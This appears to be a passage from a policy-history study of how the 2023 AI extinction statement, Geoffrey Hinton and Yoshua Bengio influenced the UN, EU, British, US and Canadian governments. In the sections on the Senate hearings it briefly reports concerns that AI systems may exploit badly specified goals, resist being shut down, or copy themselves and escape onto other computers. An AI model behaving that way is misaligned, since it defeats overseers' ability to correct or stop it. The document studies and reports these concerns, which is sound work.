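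Guterres was launching a policy brief on lies and hatred online, and he immediately added that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. But he also announced a high-level advisory body on AI, according to Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’* (2023), and appointed it that October. The Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) reported him saying that the UN was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the safe use of nuclear technology.

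The watchdog proposal probably came more from OpenAI than from the scientists. As Roose noted, Altman and two colleagues had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency in a blog post the week before the statement appeared. Guterres may have taken his sense of urgency from the statement, but the policy must have come from elsewhere, because the statement doesn't mention institutions.

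The fullest official use of the statement came on 13 September, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read it out word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament. She introduced it by saying, "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts warned us recently" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). She credited a broader group than most of the headlines did, since she included academics, but she listed developers first and did not mention Hinton or Bengio.

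She then set out three sets of measures:

- **Rules.** She called for the quick adoption of the AI Act, a proposal older than ChatGPT.
- **Governance.** She wanted a global body on the risks and benefits of AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would all take part.
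- **Innovation.** She announced that European supercomputers would open to AI start-ups so that they could train their models.

The warning could not have caused the first of these. The supercomputer scheme was the new initiative that day, and Agence Europe put it in the headline of *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. It is an odd response to a warning about extinction, because it would help more companies build AI. The warning is most likely to have influenced the proposal for a global panel. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported the two together, and a body that tells governments what scientists know is a natural response to an appeal from scientists. However, von der Leyen did not say that the statement had given her the idea, and she gave no date or budget.

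### The objections and the organisers' replies

The simplest complaint was that the statement did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, argued that people who call AI an extinction risk need to explain this. Hendrycks answered that the sentence was short so that experts could unite even if they disagreed about the nature of the risks. This is a fair account of how to build a coalition, but in giving it he conceded much of Cristianini's point. If the signatories did not agree on a mechanism, officials could learn little from their number about which danger to guard against.

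Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, expressed the same doubt. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers the following week, he wrote that the signatories included scientists he really respected, among them Bengio and Hinton, but that he did not see how AI could cause extinction. He publicly asked to talk to people who thought otherwise. Bengio's and Hinton's support therefore made a sceptical expert willing to listen, but did not change his mind. Officials with less technical knowledge might have deferred to the two scientists more readily.

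Richard Sutton, another founder of modern AI who works in Canada, was harsher. "I do not see an argument," he told Brownell, and he described the open letters as a deliberate attempt to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. The organisers stated that aim openly in *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the statement, writing that they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". Sutton objected mainly to the claim of extinction risk itself, which he thought Hinton and Bengio had made respectable without giving good reasons.

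Another objection was that the statement served the companies. Fortune's writer argued that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Amir Hajian, an executive at a small Toronto AI company, told Brownell that the warnings looked like a way for large technology firms "to build a moat", since costly safety rules would shut out competitors with less money.

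The moat argument fits Altman's other proposals better than it fits the statement, which contained no rules that could favour anyone. He had told the Senate that the government should regulate AI, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. A reader who saw his name below Hinton's could easily have assumed that the scientists endorsed those plans too. Fortune's criticism is harder to answer, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement and kept building AI, as its wording allowed.

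Hendrycks told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". In the press release, he also answered the charge that the statement distracted from present harms, saying that the world had to deal with both those harms and the risk of extinction.

Brownell also raised the question of money, since the Center and the Future of Life Institute had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also given US$30 million to OpenAI. The Center did not reply on the record. The Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that it had received nothing from the foundation since 2020 and had contacted people about the statement because it shared the Center's goal. Bengio told her that he was not affiliated with either group and that signing such letters was "essential to protect democracy, society, humanity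 and our shared future". That July, Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. He told Time that he held no equity and took a salary of one dollar a year to avoid a conflict of interest.

Hinton and Bengio had no obvious commercial motive, since Hinton had left Google and Bengio worked at a university. Their signatures were the best available answer to the suspicion that the warning was a sales pitch, which made them valuable to both the executives and the Center for AI Safety.

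### How far the influence went

On the four-level scale, the statement's strongest influence was on officials' wording. The president of the European Commission quoted it exactly in her most important speech of the year, and the UN secretary-general paraphrased it within two weeks of its publication. But the organisers wrote the statement, and neither official named Hinton or Bengio.

There is only partial evidence that the statement shaped the formal agenda. Guterres and von der Leyen both called for new international bodies soon after it was published, and both cited it in the same remarks. But OpenAI had already suggested a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and neither speaker explained where the other ideas came from. There is no sign that the statement changed a decision in Washington, Brussels or New York.

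The two scientists probably mattered most before anyone outside the field had seen the sentence. The organisers showed it to Hinton early and used both men's names to recruit others, which suggests they doubted the text could gather signatures by itself. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, told Brownell that open letters with such signatories had played a huge role in changing the conversation. As an advocate he had reason to be pleased, but he explained his satisfaction modestly, saying it was "just logically gratifying to know that we weren't crazy."

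## The British government's turn to extreme AI risks in 2023

In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk from AI only briefly, in a long policy paper about growth and regulation. By the end of October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had read out the extinction statement at the Royal Society and announced an institute to test AI models for dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". If Hinton or Bengio changed a government's decision in 2023, it was most likely Britain's. Ministers published enough dated documents to show which of their plans already existed.

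### The plans before Hinton spoke

Ministers presented the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March, a month before Hinton's departure from Google became public. In this white paper, a formal statement of policy plans, they asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, and proposed no new law for the time being. In a box on risk assessment, they gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. A central team would monitor such risks. Ministers cited no scientist for the example, and Hinton had not yet given his warning, so the idea must have reached them some other way.

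The government said specific rules for the large language models behind chatbots would be "premature" and might stifle innovation, but it raised the possibility of making companies report models above a certain size.

On 24 April, a week before the news about Hinton, Sunak and his technology secretary funded a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had first announced in March. Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made a largely economic case for the taskforce and presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

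Seven weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak described the taskforce's £100 million differently, as funding for "cutting edge safety research", the first of three plans he set out in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). The scientists could have helped to change the purpose of the spending, though they could not have caused it.

### What happened in those seven weeks

The table lists the possible causes by date, along with a September event that people could easily mistake for a cause of the summer's decisions.

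| Date in 2023 | Possible cause | What it came too late to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" | The white paper and the plan for a taskforce |
| 24 April | The taskforce's £100 million | The white paper |
| May, by the 22nd | Hinton's meeting with two ministers | The white paper, the taskforce and its funding |
| 24 May | Sunak's meeting with three laboratory chiefs | The white paper, the taskforce and its funding |
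| 30 May | The extinction statement | The white paper, the taskforce's funding and Sunak's discussion of "existential threats" on 24 May |
| 7 September | Bengio's seat on the taskforce's advisory board | Every step up to then, including the summit plan and the turn to safety research |

On 9 May a member of the House of Lords asked the government what it made of Hinton's concerns. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied on 22 May that he and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, had met Hinton that month to discuss risks, opportunities and the role of government. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. Neither minister showed any sign that Hinton had changed their mind. Camrose defended the white paper in the rest of his answer, and Smith did the same in Electronic Specifier's *Secretary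 of State Chloe Smith meets with 'godfather of AI'*, praising the government's "adaptable, proportionate, and flexible framework".

The language changed two days after Camrose's answer, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It is not clear who raised existential threats. Smith was in the room and had recently heard Hinton, but any part Hinton played in the wording is a guess. The three executives put their names to it that day and were about to sign the extinction statement, so they could easily have raised the subject themselves.

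Hinton's meeting with Sunak's advisers is harder to date. According to TechSpot, he later told the BBC's Newsnight, "I was consulted by people in Downing Street," but the advice he recalled was again about a universal basic income, which Sunak's government did not introduce.

### Sunak's use of the warning

Sunak responded to the extinction statement almost at once, and was less guarded than the White House had been. He shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that he wanted worried people to be reassured.

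On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts" near the top. No other British document ties the statement so closely to a decision. Ministers probably used the statement to justify a plan they were already making, since eight days is a short time to plan an international summit and the announcement also credited talks among the G7 countries in May and Sunak's meeting with the laboratory chiefs. The supporting quotations came from executives, including Hassabis and Amodei, and none from a university scientist.

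Smith is the only known link between Hinton and the summit. She oversaw the early preparations, according to PoliticsHome's *Former Tech Secretary Hopes AI Safety Summit Sparks "National Conversation" On Regulation*. So Hinton had a chance to persuade someone with influence over the summit, but there is no sign that it was his idea.

Sunak described the people who had warned him in different ways. In an interview on the day of the announcement, quoted in LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he credited "the creators themselves" and added that this was why he had been "bringing the companies together". Five days later, at London Tech Week, he called them "the very pioneers of AI". This describes Hinton and Bengio well, but he named nobody, and he was appearing alongside Hassabis, who had also signed the statement.

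Sunak was careful not to endorse the claim that AI posed an existential risk. Hughes (2023) reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* that when someone at the event asked whether he believed in such a risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse. Only then did he mention dangers "that some would call existential". A politician could treat the warning as a reason to act without deciding whether it was true.

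### The people closer to the decisions

Because the technology entrepreneurs Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford had jobs inside the government's AI programme, they fit Kingdon's description of a persistent advocate better than Hinton or Bengio did.

Hogarth spoke out about extreme AI risks before Hinton did. His essay *The dangerous race to God-like AI* appeared in the Financial Times on 15 April, according to Nerlich's survey of the British press. He warned that a superintelligent computer could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", and objected that a few companies were making such decisions without democratic oversight. On 18 June the government made him chair of the taskforce. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research before the summit would be a key focus.

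Hogarth also invested in technology companies, which created a conflict of interest. The government said he had agreed to precautions, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

Clifford had been advising Sunak on setting up the taskforce since April. He later became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, according to the chair of the House of Commons committee that questioned him. In early June he told TalkTV that even the short-term risks were "pretty scary", citing biological weapons and cyberattacks. Newspapers reported that he had said AI could kill many people within two years. He replied that those headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

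In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of POLITICO reported on how people linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the work on extinction risk, were influencing Sunak's plans. The dates give this account some support, since Hogarth's essay and Clifford's appointment both came before Hinton's warning. But they do not show that donors directed either man, and the laboratory chiefs had better access to Sunak than any campaign group is known to have had.

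Campaigners did not get the summit they wanted. In *Taking control*, a paper written for the 2023 summit but dated 2025, Miotti (2025) called for a global limit on the computing power used to train AI. Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, argued that voluntary promises by companies would be inadequate. He complained that "responsible capabilities scaling", a version of such promises, was on the summit's agenda. He thought an adequate summit would at least have to recognise extinction risk and agree in principle to limit the most powerful systems.

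Some of the government's advisers thought it was already giving the subject too much attention. On 6 June Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, wrote to Smith about the direction of the public debate (Lawrence, 2023). He supported the white paper and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He wanted ministers to concentrate on practical measures, such as the Online Safety Bill and a standard for recording how public bodies used algorithms. The government announced the summit the next day.

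### From the taskforce to Bletchley

Parliament was more willing than Sunak to name the two scientists. In a House of Lords debate on 24 July, one peer cited both men's forecasts of how soon highly capable AI might arrive, then read out the extinction statement. The speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was more guarded, formally putting extinction risk on its agenda without saying how serious it was. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, published in August 2023, set out twelve challenges, beginning with bias and ending with the "Existential challenge". "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life," the committee wrote, without naming them in its summary. It added that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security. Digital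 Health quoted the passage in *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*.

The committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI bill in November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, because an election would otherwise delay a bill until late 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The speech contained no such bill.

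Bengio was given an official role on 7 September, when the taskforce published its first progress report and put him on its advisory board. The other members, listed in techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, included Clifford, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. The same day, the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. The government had already funded the taskforce, chosen its chair, announced the summit and turned to safety research, so Bengio could only influence later decisions.

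Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He described losing control of AI as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), is considerably more alarming than those remarks justify.

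He also said he was acting because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". "Developers" more naturally means the companies here, though a generous reading could include Hinton and Bengio. His reasoning is close to that in Calvert's model.

The main new decision in the speech was to create an AI Safety Institute. Sunak argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The Frontier AI Taskforce had used the same phrase in its September report, when it argued for neutral testing of whether models could help people make biological weapons. The phrase is common, but the Taskforce had also made the same argument, so Sunak probably took his case for the institute from Hogarth's team. His position on regulation had barely changed since March. He said Britain's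 answer was "not to rush to regulate".

The same day, the government published its analysis of the risks in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that covered loss of control as well as misuse and harm to society. Bengio was one of eight outside experts who commented on the paper, which gave him a chance to shape the text. People who disagreed with him had the same chance, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype. The paper did not represent government policy or the reviewers' views.

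On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The AI Safety Institute later emphasised their agreement that AI "poses significant risks". The signatories also recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, from the most capable models. The declaration did not mention extinction, name a scientist or limit any company's work, so the summit was inadequate by Miotti's standard. As host, the UK Government then commissioned Bengio to chair an international scientific report on advanced AI.

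### How much the scientists changed

A minister and a peer both named Hinton in Parliament, so the case clearly reaches the first level of the four-level scale. It also reaches the second, because Sunak quoted the extinction statement word for word, although the scientists had signed the statement rather than written it.

The two men could plausibly have influenced the formal agenda. The government cited the statement when it announced the summit, and their names had helped make the statement credible. But Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the laboratories before the statement appeared.

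No British document shows that Hinton or Bengio changed a decision. The taskforce already had its money, Hogarth already held his views, and Sunak explained his actions mainly by pointing to the companies. The two scientists probably did no more than make it easier for the prime minister to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric. That may have mattered a good deal inside government, where ministers had to defend the subject to advisers like Lawrence, but few documents would record it. Bengio's appointment to chair the international report, however, gave him lasting influence over the evidence that governments received.

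### What lasted

The institute absorbed the taskforce, and by early 2024 it had begun testing advanced models for dangerous abilities before their release. In its reply to the white paper consultation, also called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government described the institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The institute continued after Sunak's government left office.

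Parliament's interest in extinction risk declined sooner. In a February 2024 report on large language models, a House of Lords committee judged existential risks unlikely in the near term. In a later debate, a peer complained that the committee had given the subject seven of the report's 259 paragraphs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. He argued that even a very small chance of such a disaster deserved more attention.

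The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Labour had also promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill to impose them by January 2026, when peers debated an international agreement on superintelligence, as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records.

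## Testimony to legislators in the United States and Canada, 2023–2024

Bengio testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after it had questioned Altman. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, wanted to write a law on AI.

### Altman's hearing in May

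Blumenthal opened the 16 May hearing by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed existing harms, including disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud, and said that job losses were "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him.

That worry shaped how Blumenthal read Altman's own warning. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman did not correct him. He talked about employment and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told them what was.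 Altman then said, still vaguely, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to the subject when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, outside audits, and safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Senator Lindsey Graham had already pressed for a licensing agency, comparing AI to nuclear power plants. So the subcommittee had heard the case for licensing, and for a test related to loss of control, before Bengio appeared.

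Most of the discussion was about other things. Near the end, Hawley read out his list of risks: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". In a memo written the same day, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed the senators' main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

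### What Bengio told the subcommittee

Bengio testified in July alongside Russell and Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He began by telling the senators that he had shortened his timeline for human-level AI, which he said could arrive within a few years or decades. He worried most that it could arrive within five years, because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare.

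*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) contains the fullest version of his argument. Bengio explained loss of control by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. An AI system can do the same with a badly specified goal. It may also work out that it cannot achieve the goal if it is turned off, and so resist shutdown. People usually close such loopholes only after someone has exploited them, but Bengio thought there might be only a few chances to get this right with a system more capable than its makers.

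He then named four factors that determine whether AI can do major harm. He called them choke points, meaning places where governments could intervene:

- Access, or who may use a powerful system and under what rules. Few people may fly a passenger jet, and Bengio wanted similar selection for the most capable AI.
- Misalignment, the gap between what a system does and what its operators intend. Independent audits could test for it, and governments could ban powerful systems whose makers could not show convincingly that they were safe.
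- Raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing power and data. Governments could monitor or restrict each of these.
- Scope of action, or how much a system can affect the world. One that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

This framework let him treat present and future harms together. A biased loan algorithm and a machine that resists being switched off are both misaligned, but the second has far more power and scope.

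His main proposals were national and international regulation with mandatory audits, much more safety research, and work on countermeasures against "rogue AIs", meaning systems that escape control or that criminals use. Several secure laboratories in different countries would develop these countermeasures under shared oversight, so that no single government or company controlled the results. His many smaller proposals included licences for people with access to highly capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and social media accounts tied to an identified person. He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

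Bengio's language was milder than the headlines about him. He wrote of "loss of control" three times and of threats to "all of humanity", but did not use the word "extinction". Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, was blunter, warning in his summary of risks "up to and including human extinction". Bengio also appealed to Altman's authority, reminding the senators that Altman had told them the technology could go "terribly wrong", although Altman's phrase in May was "quite wrong".

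### Which senators took up loss of control

Blumenthal raised the subject of extinction before any witness had spoken. The transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), quotes him as saying that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the science-fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. He told the three witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced such nightmares because it gave an "objective, fact-based" view of dangers that might include human extinction. In May he had turned a remark about human survival into one about jobs, but now he mentioned both, saying that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

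Blumenthal also wanted a new regulator to invest in research on countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", such as a system programmed to resist being turned off. He had not proposed such research in May. Countermeasures were one of the three main proposals in Bengio's written testimony, which Blumenthal had just said he had read. Blumenthal later asked Bengio about "decentralized labs", another of Bengio's ideas. This is the best evidence that Bengio's testimony affected what a senator said, though Blumenthal did not credit him with the countermeasures idea in his opening statement.

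Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. He returned to superhuman AI in the second round, imagining a system that decided for itself to release a virus or poison Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses they all agreed that such AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it might take a few years but could take a couple of decades. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". Nobody asked him how he had reached that figure or what the chance was without such regulation.

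The discussion of rogue AI ended when Hawley's turn came and he asked where companies made their computer chips. He had already said he feared a world where one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became "basically governments unto themselves". He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, then about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. These were reasonable questions, and Bengio had also raised the danger of concentrated power over AI. But Hawley did not ask anyone how people might lose control of the technology.

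The other two senators who asked questions also kept to their own subjects. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about election deepfakes, telephone scams and researchers' access to social media data. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and about musicians whose songs companies might use to train AI. She said a country singer had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

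Blumenthal returned again to the subject of control and asked whether a law should require "safety brakes", a way to shut down a system that spread like a virus. He credited the idea to Russell and the term to Microsoft. Amodei agreed, because a model would sometimes pass its tests and later prove unsafe. Blumenthal then asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do, and all three witnesses nodded.

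### Counting the words

A simple count shows how the vocabulary changed between the two hearings.

| Word or phrase | 16 May | 25 July | Speaker in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| "extinction" | 0 | 2 | Blumenthal |
| "existential" | 0 | 1 | Blumenthal |
| "loss of control" | 0 | 1 | Bengio |

The count covers everything senators and witnesses said aloud, according to the official transcripts, but not written statements or other documents submitted to the subcommittee. It also misses other wording for the same idea. Kennedy said "kill all of us" in May, and in July Blumenthal said "out of control" three times and Bengio spoke of "rogue" AI three times.

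The rise from zero to four shows at most that one senator changed how he spoke, because every use of "extinction" or "existential" came from Blumenthal. Senators mostly respond to the witnesses in front of them. In May those were two company executives and a critic who thought human-level AI might be 50 years away, while in July they included two scientists who had written at length about losing control of AI. The extinction statement also came out between the hearings, so Blumenthal could have learned the language from that. Attendance differed too, with 13 senators in May and only five in July.

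The subcommittee's next AI hearing, on 12 September, suggests that the topics discussed depended a good deal on the witnesses. The witnesses that day came from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University's law school, according to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group for its clients, lists children's safety, national security, jobs and competition among the topics, but neither extinction nor loss of control. The summary could easily have left out a passing remark about either, but it would probably have mentioned a long discussion.

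### Did the change of mind matter?

The July panel is a rough test of whether senators gave more weight to Bengio, who had changed his mind, than to Russell, a scientist who had long given warnings, or Amodei, an executive. If Bengio's change of mind had impressed the senators, one of them might have cited it as a reason to believe him or asked what had caused it.

Blumenthal acknowledged Bengio's fame, introducing him as one of the "godfathers of AI" and praising his scientific work, but he used ideas from all three witnesses. He took the shutdown requirement from Russell, along with a joke that humanity had answered a warning from aliens with an out-of-office email. He also took the most specific forecast of the day from Amodei, that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Hawley directed most of his questions to Amodei, whose company had ties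 to Google, and Blackburn directed nearly all of hers to Russell.

Russell may even have influenced Blumenthal's language more than Bengio did. Blumenthal's phrase "potentially even human extinction" is closer to Russell's written summary than to anything in Bengio's. But the phrase was common by then, and Blumenthal himself said that many other experts had made the same point.

The test is limited because the witnesses agreed on almost everything, so Blumenthal could treat them as a single body of expert opinion without deciding whom to trust. The change of mind may also have mattered earlier, when the subcommittee chose its witnesses, but the transcript does not include the reasons for those choices. Russell's invitation shows, however, that a scientist did not need to have changed sides to be invited.

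### Hinton's part

Hinton does not appear to have testified formally to the US Congress or the Canadian Parliament in 2023 or 2024. He had turned down Jim Jordan's House committee, and his known contacts with Congress in those years were private. A briefing for senators did not follow until September 2026.

No senator named Hinton at the hearings in May or July. Jon Ossoff, one of the senators who spoke with him privately in 2023, attended both. In May Ossoff asked about privacy, policing and children's use of chatbots, and in July he did not speak. Their conversation may have come after the May hearing, so Ossoff's conduct at the hearings is little evidence of whether it affected him.

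At the July hearing, Blumenthal asked about open-source models, which companies publish so that anyone can download and change them. Bengio said he had supported open source throughout his career, then quoted Hinton's question: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison "apt" and said he had been reading a biography of Oppenheimer. He was already concerned about open-source models, and he and Hawley had previously written to Meta about its release of a model called LLaMA.

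### LeCun and the sceptics

A pioneer's reputation could lend weight to doubts about AI's abilities as well as to alarm. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, also testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee, on 19 September 2023, at a hearing on AI and national security. The chair, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, welcomed him as "one of the real pioneers of machine learning", according to the committee's *Open Hearing* (2024). Warner said he was eager to hear where the technology fell short of the "loftiest claims" about it, which the two men had already discussed.

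The main policy dispute between LeCun and Bengio was over who should have access to trained models. In July Bengio had told Blumenthal that "one immediate fix" was to stop releasing large trained models to the public, because others could cheaply adapt them for disinformation. The NYU Courant Institute's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes LeCun arguing for "the rapid and free exchange" of research, code and trained models. He believed open models helped make AI safer because more people could find and correct their weaknesses, but he accepted that some models should stay closed. He also wanted governments to agree on common standards, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023).

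In July, Bengio had cited LeCun in support of his own timeline, writing that all three prize-winners now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, the two men disagreed more about how dangerous such AI would be than about when it would come.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta was the best-known company releasing its models openly. Warner had another reason to be careful. He said in his opening statement that publishing capable models helped foreign governments as well as start-ups and researchers. He treated LeCun as an authority but did not accept the policy LeCun had come to defend.

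The Senate also heard both sides in private, at nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held between September and December 2023. The first brought together company leaders such as Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg with labour and civil rights representatives. Neither Hinton nor Bengio took part. The second included the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published an essay dismissing the idea that AI would kill everyone.

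Schumer titled the eighth forum, held on 6 December, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did Andrew Ng, who had doubted the extinction statement in May. Ng wrote in his newsletter afterwards that he still worried about regulators stifling innovation and open source in the name of safety.

This forum is the clearest case of the Senate formally putting the most extreme risks on its agenda. Bengio's testimony was not the reason, because Schumer had already listed "doomsday scenarios" among his planned topics in a speech on 21 June, a month before Bengio appeared. The speech came three weeks after the extinction statement, so the two scientists' signatures could have encouraged him, as could those of Altman and the other executives.

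### Bengio and Canada's Bill C-27

Bengio had more standing in Canada, where he co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI. The government had introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Most of the bill concerned privacy, but one part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Ministers would have set many of the details through regulations.

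Critics disliked that vagueness, but Bengio had recommended the Canadian approach in his US Senate testimony because a government could update regulations faster than Parliament could pass a new law. That made sense for a technology whose dangers nobody could list in advance, but it also required people to trust ministers with powers that Parliament had not defined.

Yoshua Bengio testified before the Canadian House of Commons industry committee on 5 February 2024. He warned members that AI as capable as people might be only years away and urged them to pass Bill C-27, which included rules for AI, quickly, even if it was imperfect. He also asked for an immediate requirement that developers register the most powerful systems with the government.

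In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee amendments that would widen the bill, including new duties for makers of general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Bengio may have influenced those changes through his advisory role, but his testimony could not have, because he gave it more than two months later.

The committee had not finished its line-by-line review when Trudeau, who had just announced that he would resign, suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which killed the bill. Disputes over the bill's privacy provisions had taken up much of the committee's time. Bengio's support could do little about those disputes or the resignation. Canada passed no AI law in this period, although Bengio was better known and more closely involved with the government there than in any other country.

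### From the hearings to Senate proposals

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after Bengio testified, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. They proposed an independent body to license companies that made sophisticated general-purpose models, and they called for testing before release and reports of serious incidents. They also wanted companies to be liable for harm, and supported export controls and protection for children.

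Others besides Bengio had asked for licences and testing. Altman and Graham had discussed a licensing agency in May, and Blumenthal listed licensing among his "core standards" in July, before any witness spoke. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that social media platforms had. The framework does not include public research on countermeasures against rogue AI, the idea that Blumenthal most plausibly took from Bengio.

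A second proposal dealt more directly with catastrophe. On 16 April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group about "extreme risks". They wanted federal oversight of the largest models to stop them from helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. These risks all involved people misusing AI, not losing control of it. Bengio had warned about such weapons too, but the senators' emphasis was closer to Amodei's testimony and suited legislators used to thinking about terrorists and hostile states.

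The working group of Schumer and three colleagues published its roadmap a month later, on 15 May. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. They left most questions about risk to the Senate's committees, asking them to consider when a model should need testing before release. They addressed the scientists' central concern only by asking for an assessment of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be.

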